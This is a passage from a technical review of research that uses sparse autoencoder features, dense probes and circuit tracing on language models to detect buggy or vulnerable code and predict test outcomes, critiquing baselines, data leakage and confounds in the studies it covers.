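| HumanEval in Java | Inserted artificially | 162 | about 65 | 0.67 (Gemma) |

For each feature, they averaged the absolute difference between its activations on the buggy and patched versions across the training pairs. They kept the k features with the largest averages and used them to classify single functions with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

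Because the ranking uses absolute differences, it ignores the direction of the change. A feature that rises by 2 in half of the fixes and falls by 2 in the other half scores as high as one that falls by 2 every time, although only the second indicates which version has the bug. The forest then has to distinguish between these two kinds of feature.

The paper shows activations token by token but doesn't explain how it combines them into one value per function. In one example, the buggy code adds a slash to a database address even when no database name follows. A GPT-2 feature is more active around the operations that build the address, but the patched version builds the address too, so a feature for joining strings would show much the same pattern.

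Some baselines were classifiers that used only weighted token counts. The others were three fine-tuned encoders (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT), which are transformers that process the whole text at once. The forests trained on Gemma features beat the baselines on all three datasets.

### What the F1 scores support

Half of the functions are buggy, so flagging every function gives an F1 of 0.667. The 0.67 on HumanEval is therefore not evidence of detection by itself. The 0.76 on Defects4J is the most convincing of the three results because it is clearly above that baseline and comes from the largest test set, although the abstract gives the 0.89.

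The 0.89 score comes from a test on 36 functions. For example, a detector would get this score by catching 16 of the 18 buggy functions and raising two false alarms. It would then be correct on 32 of the 36, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75 to 96%.

Each headline score may also be the best of many attempts. Melo and colleagues trained random forests on every layer and for several values of k, but they describe only a training set and a test set, and don't say how they chose the layer for each headline score. If they chose the layer that did best on the test set, the score is too high. Suppose every layer of Gemma had a true accuracy of 70%. Measured on 36 functions, each layer's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, and the best of 26 layers would average about 85% if their results were independent. Real layers give overlapping results, which reduces the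 effect, but trying several values of k increases it.

The fine-tuned encoders performed poorly on the same dataset, which had only 144 functions to train on. The random forest's better result shows that training a forest on ready-made features works better than fine-tuning an encoder when there is very little data, but this advantage isn't specific to SAEs.

The paper reports a random split of each dataset but doesn't specify whether it assigned pairs or single functions. The feature ranking needs complete pairs from the training set, which suggests that it assigned pairs. If it assigned single functions, about four in five test functions would have their counterpart in the training data.

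Pair leakage, where one function of a pair is in the training set and its nearly identical counterpart is in the test set, can lower the score instead of inflating it. The two functions have opposite labels, so a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example would get nearly all of these test functions wrong. The leakage is a reason to distrust the F1 of 0.89, but it probably doesn't explain why the score is that high.

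Melo and colleagues' most important omission is a baseline classifier trained on the models' original activations. Without it, the results can't show whether the SAE contributed anything. They also warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics.

### Adding the missing baseline

In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) did make this comparison for security vulnerabilities. They trained their own JumpReLU SAEs on each dataset and compared a classifier on the SAE features with a linear probe on the dense activation. To limit memorization, they removed training functions that closely resembled a test function, which should also remove most counterparts. The table shows their results for CodeLlama 7B on BigVul and PrimeVul, two collections of C and C++ functions. Only 1 in 18 test functions is vulnerable in BigVul, and 1 in 45 in PrimeVul.

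| Dataset and input | Vulnerable code caught | Safe code flagged | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, dense activation | 76.9% | 13.5% | 81.7% | 0.388 |
| BigVul, SAE features | 55.5% | 1.1% | 77.2% | 0.626 |
| PrimeVul, dense activation | 69.8% | 24.4% | 72.7% | 0.153 |
| PrimeVul, SAE features | 29.3% | 4.0% | 62.7% | 0.179 |

The SAE scores higher on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between predicted and true labels. The dense probe scores higher on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of vulnerable and safe code classified correctly. The same is true of all three other models on these datasets.

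The disagreement comes largely from the thresholds. The SAE classifier flags far fewer functions, which raises its MCC when vulnerable code is rare. Shan and colleagues don't report AUROC, but it can be estimated by assuming that each classifier's scores follow normal curves of equal width for safe and vulnerable code. On PrimeVul, the estimate is about 0.80 for both classifiers, so the SAE has no advantage there. On BigVul, the estimates are 0.96 for the SAE and 0.90 for the dense probe.

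PrimeVul is more trustworthy than BigVul. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) cites work that found many wrong labels and duplicates in earlier datasets. In that work, the code model StarCoder2 had an F1 score of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul.

The full SAGE method also uses the vulnerability labels while training the SAE, which raised CodeLlama's MCC to 0.787 on BigVul and 0.238 on PrimeVul. Shan and colleagues explain the gain by "signal submersion", meaning that in deep layers the average difference between vulnerable and safe code is less than 5% as long as the average activation. That ratio matters less than it seems to, because a linear classifier can subtract the average activation as a constant. The classifier is limited instead by how much functions vary along the direction that separates the two classes.

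### Ordering a pair and labeling a single function

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this variation matters through an experiment on pairs of functions. The team, which overlaps with that of the Java paper, studied eight code models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using linear probes and no SAEs. They used only C code to control for programming language. They had good reason to, because one SAE feature in the team's vulnerability experiments turned out to detect the language, according to their code repository, *SAE Java Bug Detection*.

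The main dataset has 1,618 pairs of C functions from before and after a security fix. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of a function and computed

d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

where v̄ is the mean over vulnerable training functions and s̄ the mean over patched ones. They counted a test pair as correctly ordered if (v − s) · d is positive, meaning that the vulnerable version lies further along d. This held for 87 to 88% of pairs across most layers, compared with 50% by chance.

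When a linear probe had to label individual functions, its AUROC peaked at 0.648, and a small neural network did no better. Telling two *types* of vulnerability apart was much easier, with a median AUROC of 0.877, probably because code that builds database queries differs from code that manages memory in many ways besides the flaw.

An invented example shows how good ordering and poor labeling can go together. The scores are positions along d.

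| Pair | Vulnerable version | Patched version | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | yes |
| 2 | 35 | 20 | yes |
| 3 | 45 | 30 | yes |
| 4 | 35 | 40 | no |
| 5 | 65 | 50 | yes |
| 6 | 75 | 60 | yes |
| 7 | 85 | 70 | yes |
| 8 | 95 | 80 | yes |

In seven of the eight pairs (87.5%), the vulnerable function scores higher than its patched version. The AUROC compares each vulnerable function with all eight patched ones. The vulnerable function scores higher in 41 of these 64 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.64. No threshold labels more than 10 of the 16 functions correctly. For example, a score of 45 could belong to a vulnerable version of function 3 or a fairly safe version of function 5.

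Fixing a function usually changes its score by 15 points, but patched functions range from 10 to 80 for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes the effect of everything they share. If the real scores are normally distributed, an ordering rate of 87.5% and an AUROC of 0.648 are consistent with a correlation of about 0.89 between the two versions' scores, which is plausible for texts that differ by a few lines.

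Vasson and colleagues' probes behaved in the same way, usually ranking the role-removing edits correctly but still accepting most of the edited programs.

Melo and colleagues conclude that a vulnerability is easier to identify by comparing two versions of the code than by examining one. They suggest using the direction in code review, where a proposed change supplies both versions. A scanner checking an unfamiliar function has no second version to compare it with.

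### What else could order the pairs

The 87 to 88% result may not be due entirely to vulnerability, because the vulnerable version is the older one in every training and test pair. The direction could partly be detecting signs that someone has edited the code. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing it would require similar pairs from ordinary refactoring, which are scarce for C. Commits that *introduce* a vulnerability would also be a good test, because their newer version is the vulnerable one.

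Length is a second possible explanation, since the vulnerable functions were 20% longer on average. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the AUROC for single functions still peaked at 0.64 to 0.66. They also recomputed the direction on length-adjusted activations, but they don't report what share of pairs the new direction orders correctly, or how many pairs one would get right by always picking the longer function as the vulnerable one.

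The researchers controlled for pair leakage by keeping both versions of a function in the same cross-validation fold. They report that this changed AUROC by 0.055 when the probe used the last token and by 0.016 when it used the average over tokens. The repository lists last-token AUROCs as low as 0.447. With 1,618 pairs, that is too far below 0.5 to be chance, but near-identical training examples with opposite labels could explain it.

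Averaging over tokens instead of using only the last one made a bigger difference (0.117), which is large enough to matter for the Java results, where the method of combining tokens is unknown.

Models may also represent bugs and vulnerabilities differently. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts containing a secure and an insecure version of the same code, labeled as answers A and B, and computed a security direction from the activations at the answer token. They built a correctness direction in the same way from programs with inserted bugs. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder, the highest of five models. Security directions from Python and C++ code had similarities of 0.85 to 0.95. A detector that works on Java bugs may therefore be of little use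 for finding vulnerabilities, and vice versa.

Wendlinger and colleagues also compared the activation at each token of a program with the security direction. In their example, the three best-aligned tokens were in a function that hashes passwords safely, while a function that used the outdated MD5 algorithm contained strongly misaligned ones. But they derived the direction from prompts that present two versions of code side by side, and one example doesn't show how well it labels a single piece of code.

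### Tracing a circuit in Gemma 2

Al Atiiq and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B decides whether to answer "vulnerable" or "safe" when given a function. They used 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul and analyzed the model with Circuit Tracer, a tool that replaces each MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Circuit Tracer then estimates how much each active feature contributes to the answer and shows these contributions as a graph.

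In the graph for one buffer overflow, 1,597 of 9,944 nodes were active, with 414 in the first layer and 19 in the last. The paper concludes from this that detection uses only 16% of the model's capacity. One function is too little evidence for that claim, especially because transcoders are trained to keep most features inactive. A graph for a safe function might be just as sparse.

The paper also reports many more active units for vulnerable code, with layer averages of 25,000 to 220,000, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe code. An activation in this model has 2,304 numbers, and the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer, so these counts must be totals over many tokens. Longer functions would then have higher counts, and the paper doesn't control for function length.

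Its central claim is that the model relies on "safety detectors" and answers "vulnerable" when they find nothing. These detectors are attention heads that focus on a few tokens in safe code, supposedly those for bounds checks and the like, and spread their attention more widely in vulnerable code. Length could also explain this difference in attention, because attention weights add up to 1 and a longer function spreads them over more tokens.

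The researchers ran a more direct test by switching off parts of the model, a method called ablation. They used only functions that the model had classified correctly. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions.

| Part switched off | Vulnerable, still correct | Safe, still correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 222 |
| Layer 11 | 5 | 144 |
| 20 selected neurons in layer 7 | 42 | 209 |
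| Head 2 in layer 0 | 51 | 211 |

Head 2 in layer 0 is one of the five top-ranked safety detectors. With this head switched off, the model missed 32 vulnerable functions and misjudged only 11 safe ones. This does not fit the idea that the model answers "vulnerable" when these heads find no signs of safe code, because switching one off should then make it flag more safe code.

A simpler explanation is that the model tends to answer "safe" and that damaging it strengthens this tendency. If the 305 functions are all the ones it got right, the model caught only 35% of the vulnerable functions before the ablation and answered "safe" for 79% of the full set. The 20 neurons may still carry information about vulnerabilities, since Al Atiiq and colleagues chose them for being more active on vulnerable code. But they report no ablation of 20 random neurons, which could have shown how many of the 41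 lost detections were due to choosing these particular neurons.

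## Predicting test results from dense activations and feature graphs

A classifier can make predictions from an SAE's features or directly from the model's residual activations. A classifier that reads the activations directly is called a dense probe because it uses every number in them instead of a few active features. In Vasson and colleagues' work on variable roles, the dense probe beat every SAE-based predictor. In Shan and colleagues' work on vulnerabilities, the better method depended on the dataset and the measure. For test results, most of the evidence comes from dense probes without an SAE for comparison.

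### A dense probe before the first token

Di Cicco's June 2026 study, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first program for each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks would pass its tests. The probe's input was the model's activation at the last prompt token. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per activation.

The pipeline first rescales each of the 2,560 numbers to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, then reduces the 2,560 numbers to enough components to keep 95% of the variance. A logistic regression, fitted with a penalty on large weights, turns a weighted sum of these components into a probability of passing.

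Di Cicco chose the layer and penalty strength by nested cross-validation, so the test tasks did not influence the choice. Each of 50 random splits set aside 20% of the tasks for testing. Within the other 80%, Di Cicco compared eight layers and five penalty strengths by repeatedly training on four fifths of the tasks and scoring the remaining fifth. The classifier with the best layer and penalty strength was then retrained on the full 80% and scored once on the test tasks. The average AUROC was 0.881.

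The published margin of 0.008 applies to the average over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, a standard approximation based on 178 passes and 266 failures gives a margin of about 0.035. The probe might also do better at another depth. Di Cicco saved only layers 29 to 36, and the procedure chose one of the two shallowest, 29 or 30, in 29 of the 50 splits.

A second experiment examined whether the activations change in a recognizable way when the model repairs its own code, but it was inconclusive. The model fixed only 20 of the 266 failed tasks within four repair attempts, 14 of them on the first. Di Cicco considered 14 examples too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions.

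### Removing the effect of prompt length

Prompt length alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe could have been using it. Di Cicco removed it by residualization. For each number hⱼ in the activation, a regression on the training tasks fits a straight line

hⱼ ≈ aⱼ + bⱼL

where L is the number of prompt tokens. The probe then receives the residual, hⱼ − aⱼ − bⱼL, instead of hⱼ. The test tasks use the same aⱼ and bⱼ, so their own values don't influence the correction.

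Suppose the fitted line for one dimension is 1 + 0.01L, where L is the prompt length in tokens. A 300-token prompt with a value of 4.5 and a 500-token prompt with a value of 6.5 both have a residual of 0.5. Length accounted for the whole difference between the two values, and the residuals passed to the probe no longer contain it.

After this correction, the AUROC was 0.842. The regression removes only linear effects of length, so nonlinear ones can remain in the activation. But Di Cicco also trained a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network on length alone, and none did better than 0.657. Leftover information about length is therefore unlikely to explain most of the remaining signal. Harder tasks may also need longer descriptions, and the correction would then remove some information about difficulty, so the drop of 0.039 can't be attributed to length alone.

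Task difficulty is the most important remaining confound. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard tiers, and a probe that detected only the tier could score very well. With 148 tasks per tier and hypothetical pass rates of 80%, 32% and 8%, the overall pass rate would be about the observed 40%, and the tier label alone would have an AUROC of 0.83. Di Cicco reports no such baseline. The contest site, the type of algorithm and the expected length of the answer could also contribute to the probe's score.

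A difficulty detector can help a team decide which tasks need extra review, but the result is much weaker evidence of whether the model represents a mistake in a particular program. The gap between 0.842 and the AUROC of about 0.6 for single features in Gemma 2 2B also doesn't show what an SAE loses, because the model, the tasks and the number of inputs all differ.

### Reading the finished program

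A probe can choose among several programs for one task only if its input differs between them. In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier called OPENIA on the last layer's activation at the last generated token. OPENIA is a small neural network with two hidden layers, so it can use non-linear patterns. They tested it on five code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, which wrote ten programs per task.

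When the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, HumanEval or MBPP, OPENIA classified 73 to 79% of programs correctly. Always giving the more common answer would be right for 54 to 67% of the programs in these benchmarks, so the activations do carry information about whether a program is correct. However, what OPENIA learned on one benchmark transferred poorly to the other. The next table compares the accuracy of OPENIA, trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, with that of a constant answer, calculated from the published counts of correct and incorrect programs.

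| Model | OPENIA | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 65% | 79% |
| Code Llama 7B | 69% | 61% |
| Code Llama 13B | 64% | 59% |
| Magicoder 7B | 56% | 73% |

For two of the five models, always giving the same answer is more accurate. Bui and colleagues blame the different prompt formats of the two benchmarks. In an early trial, mixing formats in training raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.72. On tasks from existing software repositories, OPENIA's accuracy was 75 to 86%, but 75 to 88% of the programs were incorrect, so answering "incorrect" every time would be about as accurate.

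OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini also judged the same programs, using only their text, and was right for 93 to 97% of the HumanEval programs. HumanEval is old and public, which may have helped o4-mini, and its lead disappeared on most of the repository tasks. A probe is much faster, taking 0.6 milliseconds per program once the activations have been computed.

Selecting the candidate that OPENIA scored highest raised pass@1 by 1 to 6 percentage points. For Code Llama 7B, pass@1 rose from 51% to 57% on held-out tasks from the same benchmark.

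In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, probes on a single token reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench in the best setting, and models that read a sequence of tokens did not consistently do better.

### A direction from pairs of programs

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025) built training pairs from a correct and an incorrect program for the same task. Each prompt contains the task and one program and ends just before the model would comment on the code. For each pair, they subtracted one program's final-token activation from the other's. They then subtracted the mean difference and used PCA to find the main direction of variation. A program's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction.

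This method works only if the order of subtraction varies across pairs. Suppose two pairs have correct-minus-incorrect differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1). The method should find their shared part, (2, 0), but this is also their average. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA picks the second axis instead of the first. If the second pair is subtracted in the opposite order, the differences are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Subtracting their average, (0, 1), leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so PCA finds the first axis.

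They first gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a choice of one correct and three incorrect programs. On BigCodeBench, the direction picked the correct program in 50 to 56% of tasks, compared with about 25% for guessing. The average probability that the model assigned to the code's tokens picked it in only 5 to 6%.

That very low figure suggests a problem. The correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the wrong ones came from other language models. Code written by one language model is probably more predictable to another than the reference solutions are, so the direction could have succeeded by distinguishing model-written code from reference solutions.

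A second experiment removed this clue by having each model rank ten of its own programs. The table gives the percentage of 367 BigCodeBench tasks for which the top-ranked program passed.

| Model | Random choice | Direction from BigCodeBench pairs | Direction from synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
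| OpenCoder 8B | 7.6 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

The direction from BigCodeBench pairs did worse than random choice for all four models. The direction from synthetic pairs, where a single Llama model wrote both the correct and the incorrect program, did better for three. One would expect this if authorship had contaminated the first direction, although the differences are only 2 to 8 tasks.

Choosing the top-ranked of ten programs sampled at a temperature of 1 solved fewer tasks, even at best, than a single attempt at a temperature of 0.2, which solved 7.4% for Qwen and 11.4% for OpenCoder. The paper's introduction reports an average improvement of 51.1% over a single attempt, but this seems to depend on counting a task as solved when any of several top-ranked programs passes. Random selection gave a 32.5% improvement on that measure. The direction was more useful for ranking on HumanEval, where it raised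 Mistral from 34.7% with one attempt to 41.3%.

### Ranking tasks and ranking programs

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) measures how much of this kind of prediction comes from recognizing hard tasks. It reports the usual AUROC, which compares passing and failing programs across all tasks, and a within-problem AUROC, which compares them only within the same task.

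AUROC over all programs and within-problem AUROC can differ a lot. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two tasks, and nine pass on the first task and one passes on the second. A predictor that scores each program by its task's pass rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 programs, but its within-problem AUROC is 0.50 because all programs for the same task get the same score.

Qwen3-Coder 30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were each tested on judging their own programs. On LiveCodeBench, a dense probe on Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of 0.844. The model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct had an AUROC of 0.815 without any training on labels, so most of the signal was already available in the output.

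Campos and colleagues then trained the predictors on one programming language and tested them on another. The ordinary AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, but the within-problem AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64 for every method, including Ribeiro and colleagues' direction. For gpt-oss, trained methods reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78 when the training and test languages were the same. They conclude that these predictors are better for finding tasks that need checking than for choosing among candidates, which fits the small gains in the ranking experiments.

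The vulnerability probes, by contrast, ordered two versions of one function better than they labeled single functions. But those versions differed by one known edit, while ten sampled solutions to one task can differ in many ways unrelated to whether they pass.

### Functional and secure code together

Another way to hold the task constant is to train a separate probe for each task. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, did this with CWEval, a benchmark that runs a functional test and a security test on every program. They made small changes to each prompt, from one character to a whole token, and generated a program from each version at temperature 0. Each prompt has roughly 100 to 146 tokens, and 18 changes per token give around 2,000 versions.

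Some tiny changes to the prompt affected the generated code. Replacing `otherwise,` with `otherwiseV` in a task about unpacking an archive made DeepSeek-Coder leave out the check that stops files from being written outside the chosen folder.

The probes read the last prompt token and predicted whether the program would be both functional and secure. Their average AUROC was about 0.70 on held-out versions. It was 0.753 for flaws in handling untrusted input, such as SQL injection, and 0.674 for insecure settings, such as a weak encryption key. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model plans an input check ahead because the check changes the function's structure, but chooses a parameter only when it reaches that token. They appear to have defined the two groups after seeing which flaws scored high, so their p-value of 0.009 overstates the evidence.

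The position of the change might explain these scores, though task difficulty can't. The random split can put some changes to a token in the training set and other changes to the same token in the test set. At some positions nearly every change flips the outcome, so a probe could do well by recognizing where the prompt had changed. Keeping all changes to a token on the same side of the split would test this.

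### From activations to feature graphs

The probes described so far use one activation, without information about how the model computed it. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses that computation, traced in Gemma 2 2B with the same circuit-tracing tool that Al Atiiq and colleagues used.

The tool's transcoders predict each MLP's output m as m̂, so their features describe what the layer adds to the residual stream. The tool adds the error, m − m̂, back as a separate node, which keeps the model's output unchanged for the text under study.

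It then holds the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their values for that text. With these fixed, each feature's effect on a later feature is linear, and the strength of the connection from feature i to feature j is

wᵢⱼ = aᵢ × (vⱼ · J vᵢ)

where aᵢ is the first feature's activation, vᵢ is the direction it writes, J describes how the layers in between transform that direction, and vⱼ is the direction the later feature reads. If a feature is active at 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the later feature's score.

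CodeCircuit builds one such graph for each line of a program, tracing back from up to ten likely next tokens. It removes the nodes with little influence and summarizes the rest in a list of statistics:

- the number of active features, the number kept from each layer, and their average and maximum activation
- the total influence of the error nodes, meaning the part of the computation that the transcoders fail to explain
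- the number of connections and their density, E / (V(V − 1)) for V nodes and E connections
- how often the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node, and the length of the shortest path from input to output
- the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy of the traced tokens

A set of decision trees then uses these statistics to predict whether the line is correct. The statistics describe how many features were active, how strongly they fired and how they were connected, but not which features they were, so the prediction doesn't use the features' meanings.

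| Language | CodeCircuit AUROC | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.514 |
| Java | 0.681 | 0.575 |
| C++ | 0.722 | 0.591 |

CodeCircuit trains on labels for correct and incorrect lines, while the baselines use output probabilities or simple measures of how the activations change, without training on such labels. The table doesn't include a dense probe trained on the same labels, so we can't tell from it whether the graph predicts correctness better than dense activations do. When He and colleagues trained on one programming language and tested on another, the AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62.

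The labels also make it possible to predict a line's correctness partly from its position. They come from GPT-4o, not from tests, and GPT-4o was told to mark every line after the first violation as incorrect too, so later lines are more likely to be labeled incorrect. The number of active features may also grow with the amount of text before the line. If programs had five lines and 30% of them went wrong at a randomly chosen line, about 18% of lines would be labeled incorrect, as in the Python data, and the line number alone would have an AUROC of 0.66. That is close to the Java result and well above all the Python baselines.

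They also present a binary search in which the model wrote `high = mid`, which can loop forever. Switching off one feature made it write `high = mid - 1`. This is a single example without control features, so switching off a different feature might have produced the same correction.

Dense activations can be used to find the faulty line without a feature graph, at least in programs already known to be wrong. In the best setting tested in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a ranking based on these activations placed the point of failure among the top three lines in 81% of cases. Telling good lines from bad ones across a mix of correct and incorrect programs was much harder.

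### Sparse and dense probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with probes on dense activations on a large scale, though not for code correctness. It covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The probes used activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The dense probes used five kinds of classifier.

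To avoid using test data to choose a method, they picked one method per task using validation data, then compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. When SAE probes were included, they picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no average gain when data were poor, even though SAEs might be expected to help most there because their features already resemble concepts. The tests used as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, and up to half of the labels flipped at random. The SAE probes also often performed worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

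How well SAE probes compare with dense probes depends heavily on the strength of the dense baselines. SAE probes on the last token beat the dense baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the dense probes could also use all the tokens, through a learned weighting. CodeCircuit's comparison with untrained confidence scores can also be criticized for using weak baselines.

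This is strong evidence against using an SAE by default for classification tasks that have labels, such as predicting test results. Code could still be an exception, and an SAE trained on code might do better than the general-purpose ones in these experiments.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that such comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Detecting or steering a concept requires someone to name it first, and other methods already detect and steer named concepts well. A dense probe has an advantage in detection because an SAE computes its features from the activation and can only lose information. They argue that SAEs are most useful for finding unknown concepts, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. An SAE offers thousands of candidate concepts to search, while a dense probe gives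 one direction without an explanation.

In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, for example, a feature that separated human from AI-written texts well turned out to fire mainly on punctuation. This led them to discover that the AI texts usually ended with a period and the human texts more often with a space. They could also reach this conclusion by running a dense probe over millions of other tokens and looking at where it was most active, but a dense probe gives only one overall pattern, while separate features can reveal several.

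For code, Peng and colleagues' distinction shifts the task from predicting whether a program will fail to finding what failing programs have in common. Tahimic and Cheng partly did the second, since they started from test results and looked for a feature that might explain them. A concept found this way still needs to be tested on new programs by adding or removing the property while keeping the task the same.

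## What a fixed experimental pipeline has to hold constant

The experiments on code differ in so many settings that a higher score in one study may not be due to better features. To prevent this, researchers can use a fixed pipeline, a sequence of experimental steps whose settings they choose in advance and keep the same across models or studies. The table compares the settings of four experiments.

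| Setting | Tahimic and Cheng | Vasson and colleagues | Melo and colleagues (Java) | Di Cicco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Program passes its tests | Variable has a given role | Function dates from before a fix | Program passes its tests |
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | Five models, 2 to 12 billion parameters | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B | Qwen3-4B |
| Dictionary | Gemma Scope, 16,384 features per layer | Four public releases, about 16,000 to 131,000 features per layer | Public SAEs for each model | None (dense probe) |
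| Layer rule | Best score in 26 layers | Average of four preset layers | All layers tried, final rule unstated | Cross-validation on training tasks |
| Token | Last prompt token | New mention of the variable after the statement | Method of combining tokens unstated | Last prompt token |
| Prompt | Task, three tests, `# Solution:` | Source code, or an MBPP task for interventions | Java function | LiveCodeBench task |
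| Tests | Three, visible in the prompt | Three, visible, for interventions only | None | LiveCodeBench tests |
| Split | 50/10/40 by task | 60/20/20 by groups of related files | 80/20, unit unstated | 50 random 80/20 splits by task |
| Selection statistic | t-statistic or separation score | AUROC | Mean absolute difference | Logistic regression |
| Control | One feature from layer 1 | Text classifiers, ten random features from the same layer | Token-count classifiers, fine-tuned encoders | Prompt length |
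| Metric | F1, AUROC, programs fixed and broken | AUROC, role changes with passing tests | F1 | AUROC |

Sieve doesn't line up with any of these columns, because Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs and wanted one construct to disappear.

### Which results can be compared

The F1 scores in the table can't be compared directly because the score from flagging everything differs between datasets. It is 0.824 on the dataset Tahimic and Cheng used, slightly above their result of 0.821. On Defects4J it is 0.667, so the 0.76 that Melo and colleagues got is better evidence of detection, even though it is the lower score.

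AUROC doesn't have this problem, but it still depends on the label and the examples. Vasson and colleagues' single features reached 0.722 to 0.782, compared with about 0.6 for Tahimic and Cheng's, but the variable's role was already visible in the code, whereas the program Tahimic and Cheng wanted to predict did not exist yet. Di Cicco's probe reads the same token as Tahimic and Cheng's features but is no more comparable to them.

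The closest match is between the two sets of interventions on Gemma 2 2B. Both added or removed feature directions, using Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 features per layer, MBPP tasks and visible tests. Without intervention, the model passed similar shares of the tasks, 29.9% in one study and 33 of 121 (27%) in the other. Removing a direction often broke programs in both studies, but only this broad finding is comparable. Tahimic and Cheng report the share of passing programs that broke, whereas Vasson and colleagues report changes in the pass rate on tasks they had picked because a role was present.

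Comparisons are safer within one study than across studies. Vasson and colleagues tested their four predictors on the same variables in the same layers, so differences in variables or layers can't explain the gaps between them. Their comparisons between models are less reliable because each model family came with its own SAEs. If features work better in Gemma than in Llama, the reason could be the model or the SAEs.

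### One correctness direction, 576 configurations

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, measured how much such settings matter. They started from the correctness direction in the 2025 study by Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues, which had used a single choice for each setting. The test is the same choice among four programs, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They varied seven settings:

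- the method, either PCA or the mean difference between correct and incorrect programs
- the token position, either the last token or an average over the program's tokens
- the prompt for building the direction, which either shows only the task and program, asks the model to consider the program's correctness, or tells it to write a correct or an incorrect program
- the prompt for testing, limited to the first two of these because the last one gives away the answer
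- the source of the training pairs, which is the benchmark itself, MBPP+ or a set of synthetic tasks
- the benchmark, HumanEval or BigCodeBench
- the model, one of the same four with 7 to 8 billion parameters

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations. Separate validation tasks determined the layer for each one.

With the 2025 study's settings, the direction found the correct BigCodeBench program in 40 to 43% of tasks. With the mean difference, averaging over tokens, and the plain prompt for both building and testing the direction, it found the correct program in 71 to 77% of tasks on the same models and benchmark. This difference is larger than the gap between many of the methods this literature compares.

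The 40 to 43% is also lower than the 50 to 56% that the 2025 study published for BigCodeBench. Ribeiro and colleagues report that they could reproduce the published accuracies, but for the new experiments they built the prompts with chat templates instead of joining plain strings. That may explain part of the difference.

### Splitting up the variance

To find out which settings were responsible, they used an analysis of variance. It divides the variation in accuracy into a share for each setting by itself and a share for each combination of settings. A setting can matter a lot in combination and not at all by itself, as in this invented example:

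| | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 50% | 70% |
| Average over tokens | 70% | 50% |

Both rows and both columns average 60%, so all of the variation comes from the interaction between token position and benchmark.

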